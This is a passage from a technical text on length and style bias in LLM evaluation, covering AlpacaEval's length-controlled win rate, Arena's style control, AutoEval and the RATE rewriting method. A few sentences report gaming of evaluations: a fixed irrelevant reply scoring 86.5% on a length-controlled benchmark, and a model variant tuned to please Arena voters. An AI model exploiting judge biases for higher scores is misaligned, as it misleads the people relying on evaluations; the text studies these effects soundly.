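One model wrote all these answers, so a score that completely removed the effect of length, and nothing else, would stay near 50%. The length-controlled win rate stays fairly close to that in the first four rows. In the last row, it falls by 18 points, while the ordinary win rate falls by 4. The longest answers may well have been worse, but the regression also had to extrapolate furthest for them.

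A developer can exploit the win rate's remaining sensitivity to length without truncating responses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that follows instructions about length. Its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

### When the extra length is useful

The most serious objection is that, even if the regression fitted perfectly, the adjustment could remove real improvements along with padding. Suppose a user asks why a car will not start. One answer covers a flat battery, and another also covers the starter motor and the fuel pump. A good judge should prefer the second answer because it is more useful, but it is also longer. The regression has a term for length but none for coverage, so it counts the benefit of the extra causes as an effect of length. Setting the length term to zero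 then removes that benefit. In the worked example, the win rate would fall from 59% to 40% even if the extra text supplied missing steps that the user needed.

Adjusting win rates for length risks over-adjustment, as controlling for any mediator does. Dubois and colleagues concede that their score rests on a simplifying assumption, that one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. That seems right for a summary with a word limit but wrong for troubleshooting advice, and for many questions nobody has said how long the answer should be. AlpacaEval still shows the ordinary win rate too. A large gap between the two scores indicates that length affects the result, but not whether the length was useful.

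The correction can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the feature that the researchers specified. If two answers are equally long, the judge may still prefer the one with headings and bold type. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges strongly preferred a version formatted in markdown to plain prose with the same content. Length control would correct for this preference only to the extent that formatting makes answers longer. Researchers can add more features to the regression, but only those they have thought of. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues have since obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a fixed reply unrelated to the questions.

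### Matching lengths before the comparison

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes a different procedure, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. The references are GPT-4's answers in the five word-count ranges. If the tested model writes 500 words, the judge compares that answer with the 400–600 word reference for the same instruction. This requires no regression, and the judge's verdict is on two answers that actually exist.

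The method comes from the paper's model of an answer's quality as proportional to the sum of desirability and information mass. Only information mass grows with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is higher for varied text than for repetitive text. To test the effect of desirability, they kept entropy about the same and changed the answers in other ways. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Prompts for illogical, biased or toxic answers also lowered the win rate, while a prompt for logical answers raised it. To test the effect of information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers, and the detailed ones won more often.

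These experiments are good evidence that the judge did not simply count words. They are weaker evidence that it rewarded useful information, because entropy does not depend on whether a statement is true or relevant. A long digression can have high entropy. Asking for detail may also change an answer's formatting and tone. Entropy also rose by only about 26% from the shortest word range to the longest, while answers became six times as long.

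The paper also checked both corrections against human judgments. Twenty-five professionals and researchers from the technology industry compared answers with the ordinary baseline and with length-matched references. The table shows win rates in percent. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

| Answers | People, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
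| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

The third column is a better test of the length-controlled win rate than the first. The length-controlled score is meant to predict what would happen if the lengths were equal, so it is unfair to compare it with the first column, which records what people thought of answers with different lengths. The researchers make that comparison and conclude that the score is unreliable, since it misses by up to 24 points for GPT-4. Compared with the third column, the regression was within 4 points for the detailed answers, but it missed by almost 10 for GPT-4's enhanced answers and by more than 18 for Llama's concise ones. Concise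 answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, so the regression again had few equal-length cases to learn from.

AdapAlpaca's win rates were within 1.2 points of the human win rates in every row. However, the judge and the people compared the same pairs, so this shows that they agreed about those pairs, and both could have favored the same surface features. People did respond to the difference between concise and detailed answers, which changed their win rate for GPT-4 by 51 points against the ordinary baseline, about as much as it changed the judge's.

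Matching has its own drawbacks. The word ranges are wide, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a 180-word reference and still count as matched. A model told to write 900 words on a simple question may produce an unnaturally weak reference, and the researchers acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality. Over-adjustment also remains a problem, because a model that uses 300 extra words well is compared with a longer reference, and longer references were also stronger up to 800 words.

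The paper applied AdapAlpaca to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models 39–45% longer. From the smallest model to the largest, ordinary win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and AdapAlpaca win rates rose by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. So between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after length matching. These shares are approximate because the two win rates use different reference answers.

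### Do judges still favor longer answers?

Researchers still use length-controlled scores. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports them under AlpacaEval's official protocol. Weng and colleagues used Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark that includes length as a feature in its Bradley-Terry regression. Their brevity method still scored higher than the two competing methods after that correction. But the judge in the original AlpacaEval experiments dates from 2023, and newer judges may treat length differently.

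Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much an answer's length affects judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect, while most judges in *Judging the Judges* leaned towards longer answers. All five judges in the second study were also among the 21 in the first, so the choice of judges cannot explain the difference.

| Judge | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Preference for the longer of two similar answers |
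| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two columns measure different things. Norman and colleagues calculated the difference in length between the answers in each of MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs and correlated it with the judge's verdict. This correlation does not control for other differences between the answers, such as accuracy and completeness. If longer answers in the set were usually better, a fair judge would show a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero would mean that the judge penalized length.

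*Judging the Judges* tried to vary length while keeping the substance fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers and a longer version of each that was meant to add no facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Llama's +0.44 could mean, for instance, that it chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the shorter one 28%.

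A judge that used length mainly to choose between otherwise about equal answers would score high on the second measure and much lower on the first, because most ordinary pairs differ in quality. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. If length decided even 10% of the verdicts on ordinary pairs and the rest had nothing to do with length, the correlation would be roughly 0.08, many times higher than any that Norman and colleagues found. So either length decides very few of those verdicts, or something else in the pairs counteracts its effect.

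The second study also has weaknesses. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14. The preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are well outside that range, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could easily be due to chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. The study scored answers by actual length, so in those pairs it counted the original as the longer answer.

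The judge's instructions also matter. When *Judging the Judges* asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Norman and colleagues suppressed the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, and warn against applying their result to other instructions or tasks. A developer who changes the judge's prompt would have to remeasure how the judge reacts to length.

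The regression can fit a preference for either longer or shorter answers, and some reward models now penalize length. When the judge does so, φ is negative, and setting the length term to zero raises a wordy model's score. For example, if a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is −0.5 and the model term is zero, the ordinary win rate is 41% and the length-controlled one is 50%. If the judge marked those answers down for needless padding, the correction would remove a deserved penalty.

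## Adjusting human votes for style on the Arena leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues checked their length correction against Chatbot Arena, where people judge the responses. But people respond to style too, so in August 2024 Arena's researchers began adjusting the votes for style. The site started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became the company LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

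### From votes to scores

A visitor can choose one of the two anonymous answers, declare a tie, or call both bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes.

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, as in reward-model training, except that each language model has a single strength β, whereas a reward model scores every answer separately:

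P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Leaving ties aside, let Y_i be 1 if the model on the left won battle i and 0 if it lost. X_i is a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. X_i · β is then the left model's strength minus the right model's. The regression chooses the strengths that minimize

(1/n) Σ_i loss( σ(X_i · β), Y_i )

where n is the number of battles and the loss is the same negative log-probability as in reward-model training. Arena also gives more weight to battles involving models that have appeared less often.

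Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so Arena has to fix the overall level. LMArena (2025) set Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114 points and measured the others relative to it. As in chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second model, so it should win about 51% of their battles. It should win 78% of its battles against Granite 4.1 8B, which had 1,305 points.

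### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced style control, describes two hypothetical models. Model A gives correct but terse answers. Model B makes more mistakes but writes long, well-formatted answers. The ordinary regression credits all of B's wins to its strength β_B, whatever the voters liked about the answers. Style control adds a second set of terms:

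(1/n) Σ_i loss( σ(X_i · β + Z_i · γ), Y_i )

Z_i contains the differences between the two answers in four style features, which are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. γ contains one coefficient for each feature. The regression estimates β and γ together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β.

For each feature f, the difference is relative to the total in the two answers:

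(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which are almost the same length, the formula gives a difference of 20/1,020, or 0.02. The difference rises to 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, because one is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then rescaled the four features so that their coefficients could be compared.

Suppose model B's responses are always twice as long as model A's, and B wins 55% of their battles. We can treat this length difference as one unit on the rescaled length measure. A 55% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so B's extra length adds 0.249 to its log-odds of winning, and its strength must be about 0.05 lower than A's. With equal length and formatting, B would win only 49% of the battles, and the models would swap places on the leaderboard.

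Arena uses the same γ for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each one. Arena can therefore estimate the effect of length from battles between other models and apply it to a model that always writes long answers. But this works only if voters reward extra length about equally in every model's answers.

### The first results

The table gives the style coefficients from August 2024. LMSYS also fitted the regression with only length and with only the three formatting features.

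| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered most. One unit of extra length was worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, while one unit of extra lists was worth about 5. For comparison, 34 points separated the first and fifteenth models on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

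The list coefficient was more than three times as high when the regression left out length. Longer answers tend to have more lists, so without a length term the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. The same overlap may also explain part of the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found among annotators. The length coefficient barely changed when LMSYS added formatting to the regression.

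The corrections moved some models by many places:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Four of these models started in sixth place because of how the leaderboard handled uncertainty. When LMArena changed the method in November 2025, it explained that a model's rank had been one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Many models therefore tied, and a small change in score could move one of them several places.

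Llama 3.1 405B ranked sixth overall both before and after the full correction, although LMSYS described it as rising substantially. It rose from fourth to third on hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first on those prompts, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while adjusting for length moved it up only two, even though length has a much larger coefficient. A coefficient gives the effect of one unit of a feature, but the size of a model's correction also depends on how much its style differs from its opponents'. Claude 3 Opus probably wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with little formatting.

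LMArena examined votes from April to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients were fairly stable, so voters' tastes do not seem to have changed quickly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a separate leaderboard based on human votes, also found strong preferences for length and formatting.

The blogger ascl1u tried to predict 140,000 Arena votes from style alone. The model had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and explained about 4% of the variance. Word count was the best predictor. A score for sycophancy had no significant effect, which fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for people.

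Four percent is larger than it sounds because a single vote is very noisy. A model that writes longer answers than its opponents benefits in many battles, and over thousands of votes this can easily decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the chatbot's tone in each conversation as one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. The table compares the full regression with one that left out length and formatting.

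| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but emoji alone did not help. The coefficients for positive and very positive tone were about a third to a half smaller in the full regression, presumably because cheerful answers also tended to be longer or more formatted. The coefficient for length was still more than five times as large as any other. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose.

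Chen and colleagues also calculated raw win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates are not adjusted for other factors, so they may also reflect differences in length or quality.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, with prompts like "Roast me", and reward it for complying. In those cases the harsh tone is part of what the user requested, so a regression that treats it as style removes some of the credit for following the instruction.

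### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. But voters had seen Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, not the version Meta released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policy.

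The downloadable version did much worse, ranking 260th on the text leaderboard in November 2026. Most of the models above it are newer, but it also ranked below older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash (217th), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (236th) and Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B (252nd), which was already on the leaderboard in August 2024. The experimental version still made the top ten when LMArena's *Arena-Rank* applied the ordinary regression to the votes from mid-2025.

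The drop that Chen and colleagues found suggests that some of the experimental model's advantage came from length, formatting and tone. But the main problem was that the public would get a different model. Style control could not have revealed this, because the regression's only information about a model is its name and answers. People discovered the mismatch by comparing the leaderboard entry with what Meta had released.

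Style control also can't identify what produced the rest of the advantage. The experimental model may have been better in substance, or Meta may have tuned it to please voters in ways that none of the features measure. The large gap between the two versions doesn't show which explanation is right, because they could have differed in both respects.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

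Developers may still test several private variants and release the one that voters like best. This resembles best-of-N selection, applied to models instead of answers. Arena marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. This protects against a variant that won by luck, but not against one that won because of its style.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

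Style control began as an optional view. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early April 2025 lists the unadjusted rank before the style-controlled rank, with Grok-3 first without style control and third with it. By late August 2025, style control seems to have become the default. Arena wrote in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the leaderboard for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry regression because style had different effects there, which would be an exception only if the other leaderboards used style control.

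More recent evidence also indicates that the default text ranking is very probably style-controlled. Arena's *FAQ* from September 2026 says that the site adds features to its regression to control for style. In *Text style control is out of sync*, posted on Hugging Face in 2026, the user andreferretti reported that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the published style-controlled scores, and an Arena employee then added it.

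In April 2026 Arena published its historical scores with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. Its other six leaderboards, which cover web development, images and video, had only one version.

The features are probably still the original four: length, headers, bold text and lists. Arena's copy of Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's 2024 post, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, listed these in October 2026. Arena's copy of the sentiment post still said that sentiment control would be added to all categories "soon", a year and a half after the post first appeared, and the changelog does not record this change.

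Arena has used the same method to correct for effects other than style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

Two months later, Arena launched a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference. Arena describes factuality as one of users' most persistent questions. A factuality score adds separate information about the substance of responses, while style control only subtracts the estimated effect of certain features.

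### AutoEval

A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it can appear on the leaderboard. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which predicts a model's score within an hour by replacing the voters with a reward model trained on millions of past Arena votes. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from recent battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to score both answers. It converts the difference in scores into a probability that the new model wins. These predicted votes go into the regression together with human votes on the other models.

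To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released after that. The predicted scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. AutoEval also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap was larger than 10 points.

Arena says that AutoEval follows the "exact same" ranking method as the live leaderboard, which for text should include style control, but its description of AutoEval does not mention style. Applying style control would be easy, since the new model's answers exist and a program can count their tokens and headers.

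The correction might not be enough. The reward model learns from uncorrected votes, including the voters' preference for long answers. Most of the votes in the regression still come from people, so γ mainly reflects how much people value length. If the reward model favored length more than people do, as the reward models of Singhal and colleagues did, the correction would remove too little, and wordy new models would score too high. The close match with human votes suggests that any such error was small for the models Arena tested, but, as with AlpacaEval, it is not evidence that the scores measure substance.

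### Style and quality in the same votes

Arena randomizes which models are compared, but not the style of their answers. Answers differ in length and format, often for reasons that also affect their quality. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is therefore observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Chen and colleagues have the same concern about tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

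If stronger models write longer answers on average, the regression can account for their extra wins through the model strengths β. But it can't account for differences in quality among a single model's answers. Suppose that voters care only about correctness, and that models solve more math problems correctly when they write out the steps. Longer answers will then win more often, so the regression will estimate a positive γ, and the leaderboard will lower the scores of models that regularly write out their steps.

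The estimated γ could also be too low. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, longer answers will tend to contain more mistakes. This will lower the estimate and leave some of the reward for padding in the scores.

Another difficulty is that the regression fits one set of coefficients to all voters and prompts on a leaderboard. If half the voters have a length coefficient of 0.5 and the other half are indifferent to length, the regression will estimate a γ of roughly 0.25. For a model whose answers are one unit longer than its opponents', this removes only half of the length advantage among the first group and unfairly penalizes the model among the second. The adjusted score would then match neither group's view of the model at equal length.

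The style people want also depends on the prompt. They probably want a list when they ask for a packing list, but not when they ask for a condolence letter. Arena acknowledges that uses can differ by leaving style control off by default on its search leaderboard. Separate regressions for different kinds of prompts would help, but each would have fewer votes, and voters would still disagree within each category.

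Over-adjustment is a problem here, as it is for length-controlled win rates. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, which is a good reason for a voter to prefer it.

LMSYS calls style a confounder but adds that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Style is closer to a mediator here, like length on AlpacaEval, so whether to remove its effect depends on what the reader wants to know. The unadjusted score is a better guide to which chatbot people will enjoy using, while the style-controlled score better indicates which would win if both wrote in the same style, provided γ is accurate.

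### The randomized trials

In a 2024 post, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials on the effects of length and formatting. The version on Arena's site in October 2026 still describes the trials as a future plan. Arena has apparently not published any, since neither its changelog, which goes back to July 2025, nor its research posts since November 2025 mention one.

Arena has enough traffic to run a randomized experiment, as its experiment with one-model chats shows. In a simple design, the site would randomly show voters either a model's original answer or a version with the same content and different formatting. Random assignment would make hard prompts and correct answers about equally common in both groups, so a difference in win rates would measure the effect of formatting on votes. The hard part is changing the formatting without changing the content.

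## Rewriting responses to isolate the effect of one feature

Researchers can ask a language model to make an answer longer or more cheerful without changing anything else, then score both versions with a reward model. The two versions form a content-matched pair, meaning that they should have the same substance and differ in one surface feature. Unlike the regressions used in AlpacaEval and Arena, this method produces the answer in the other style, so the reward model can score it directly.

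### Why average rewards mislead

Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers can give a misleading estimate of how much a reward model favors length, because the long answers may also differ in other ways, such as being correct more often. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are correct but only 40% of the short ones, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, and the reward model appears to give 0.4 points for length. Conversely, a model that rewards only length will seem to reward helpfulness if the helpful answers in the data are longer, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE*. Collecting more answers of the same kind does not help, because they will have the same correlation.

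A regression can adjust for correctness only if someone has measured it. Rewriting doesn't require a list of other variables, because the original and the rewrite share every feature the rewriter didn't change. In the example, a long correct answer would still be correct and score 1 after shortening, so the estimated effect of length would be zero.

However, rewriters also change features they weren't asked to change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers to train reward models, acknowledges that ideal counterfactual texts can't be obtained and that a language model can only approximate them. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. The model tends to produce tidy formatting and a slightly formal tone whatever the instruction. If a reward model gives higher scores to tidy text, the rewritten answer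 gains points unrelated to the feature under study.

### The second rewrite

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite. The procedure starts with a set of answers, each labeled as having the feature (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0). GPT-4o rewrites each answer to the opposite value, and then rewrites the result back to the original value. The reward model scores the texts. If r₀ is the score of the original, r₁ that of the rewrite and r₂ that of the text rewritten back, the effect of the feature on one answer has two possible estimates:

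| | Original lacks the feature | Original has the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rewrite | r₁ − r₀ | r₀ − r₁ |
| Two rewrites (RATE) | r₁ − r₂ | r₂ − r₁ |

The naive estimate is the average score of the original responses that have the feature minus the average score of those that don't.

Suppose a text without the feature scores 2.0, a rewrite that adds the feature scores 3.5, and a second rewrite that removes it again scores 3.0. The estimated effect of the feature is 1.5 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.5 if it is compared with the second rewrite. The original and the second rewrite both lack the feature, so the 1.0 difference between them must come from something else, in this case incidental polishing. The first rewrite was polished too, so the 1.5 estimate includes that gain.

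Reber and colleagues print many such triples, with scores from a public reward model called ArmoRM. Three of them show how much the second rewrite can matter:

| Original answer | Feature | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short explanation of why people shake their limbs after stretching | Length | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
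| Short, untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives | Length | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Misspelled film review that begins with "Imagine" | Opening vowel | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0.095 | −0.032 | −0.001 |

In the first row, the estimated effect of length changes sign, because the answer scored best after GPT-4o had lengthened it and shortened it again. In the last row, the feature is whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not affect the score. GPT-4o changed "Imagine" to "Picture" and also corrected the spelling. The misspellings had lowered the original review's score, so with one rewrite, the opening vowel seems to lower it by 0.032 points.

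The paper also lists eight randomly chosen answers from a set of explanations written for Reddit. Across these eight, the average estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's length bias, but the gap is consistent with the paper's full results, where the two methods gave very different estimates.

### Adding a feature and removing it

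RATE reports three averages. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers answers that originally lacked the feature, and measures what adding it does to the reward. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers answers that originally had it, and measures how much reward the feature contributes there. The overall average treatment effect (ATE) weights the two by the number of answers of each kind:

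ATE = (n₁ / n) · ATT + (n₀ / n) · ATU

The ATT and ATU can differ greatly. Lengthening a one-line answer may raise its reward a lot, while shortening a 500-word answer may hardly lower it. The ATU is more useful before training a policy that still writes mostly short answers, since any reward the policy gains from length would come from making those answers longer.

### What the theorem proves

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is correct on average if two assumptions hold. They divide a response into the feature W, the properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as topic and language), and the incidental properties ξ that rewriting may change (such as spelling and word choice).

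One assumption is that a rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the rewriter. The draw must not depend on whether GPT-4o is adding the feature or removing it, or on whether this is the first rewrite or the second. The other assumption is that incidental properties contribute separately to the reward:

R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ)

For an answer that lacks the feature, the first rewrite scores A(x, 1, Z) + B(x, ξ′), and the second, which removes the feature again, scores A(x, 0, Z) + B(x, ξ″). Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the two B terms have the same expected value and cancel in the average difference, leaving the effect of the feature, A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z). With only one rewrite, the difference also includes B(x, ξ′) − B(x, ξ), where B(x, ξ) comes from the original answer, and this may not average to zero. In the worked example,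 the two terms differed by 1.0.

By the theorem, all three RATE averages are unbiased and √n-consistent, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the typical error. The theorem also requires bounded rewards and a random sample that includes both kinds of answers. The cancellation happens only on average, so the estimate for a single answer, like the one of 0.5, may just reflect an unlucky second draw.

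The size of the error depends on how the assumptions fail. Suppose GPT-4o's polish adds 1.0 points to the score when it lengthens a text but only 0.7 when it shortens one. RATE will then overstate the effect of length by 0.3, whether the original was long or short. If instead the polish accumulates, so that a second rewrite adds another 0.3 points, RATE will understate the ATU by 0.3 and overstate the ATT by the same amount. These errors cancel in the ATE if half of the answers have the feature, but they create a false difference between the ATT and the ATU.

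Additivity can also fail. If length adds 0.5 points to a polished answer's score but only 0.1 to a sloppy one's, RATE's estimate will be about 0.5 even for a set of sloppy answers, because both texts it compares are polished.

### Testing RATE where the effect is known

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built cases where they could predict the result. In one, they replaced the reward model with a small, accurate classifier that scores how positive a film review is. A review's length should have almost no effect on that score. They drew eleven samples of about 9,100 reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. Across the samples, the share of long reviews rose among the positive ones and fell among the negative ones, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The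 naive method's estimate of the effect of length grew across the samples, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

Another experiment estimated how much helpfulness raises ArmoRM's score. It used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. The researchers varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity across samples, from a first sample in which half of the complex answers were helpful to a last in which all of them were. The true effect should be positive and the same in every sample. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and using two rewrites gave steadier estimates than using one.

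These are good tests of whether RATE ignores a misleading correlation, but weaker tests of whether it gets the size of a real effect right, because an estimate can be stable and still be consistently too high or too low.

RATE also changed the assessment of three public reward models. The naive comparison overstated the length bias of the first, FsfairX. A separate team at NCSOFT had designed the second to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases. By RATE's estimates, the NCSOFT model had no length bias but penalized complex answers. The third, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalize complexity. The method is cheap enough for routine use, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

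### Skew and miscalibration

RATE measures how much a feature changes a score, but not how much the feature should matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judgments to measure that. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. As in RATE, they compared the two rewrites with each other, so both texts had been through the rewriter. Unlike RATE's rewriter, GPT-4o also saw the question when rewriting.

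Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. The other features had 300 participants each, recruited online in the United States and Britain. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose between the answers.

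Two rates summarize the results:

- **Skew rate:** the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with the stronger feature.
- **Miscalibration rate:** the share of pairs in which an evaluator's choice differs from that of the human majority.

A skew rate of 50% means no overall preference. The human skew rate is the natural comparison, but matching it does not guarantee agreement. If a model prefers the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the other 50, both have a skew rate of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so the miscalibration rate is 100%. The miscalibration rate is always at least the difference between the two skew rates.

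On average, the models preferred the version with the stronger feature in more than 60% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, 40.6% for sycophancy and about 13% for structure.

The skew rates explain some of these differences. Reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they were nearly indifferent to jargon while people disliked it. Two evaluators with these jargon rates would disagree about 49% of the time if their choices were unrelated, and the reward models did no better than that.

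By contrast, the reward models preferred structured answers just as often as people did, and both did so in most pairs. The low miscalibration rate for structure therefore means that models and people responded to it in the same way, not that it had little effect on the scores.

### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer having each feature and being preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. If every pair contributes one answer with the feature and one without, this correlation is twice the skew rate minus one, so the averages would correspond to skew rates of 44% and 68%. The human average combines opposite reactions, since people liked structure and disliked jargon.

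All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, so they may well share biases that other reward models lack. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, the preferred answers contained more jargon than the rejected ones. Yet when other people compared versions of the same answer with and without jargon, they mostly chose the one without. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was easier to notice once it was the main difference. Another possible reason is that answers with jargon in the training data were often better informed, and people chose them despite the jargon. A reward model trained on those choices cannot easily separate the effect of jargon from the effect of being better informed.

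### Training on rewritten answers

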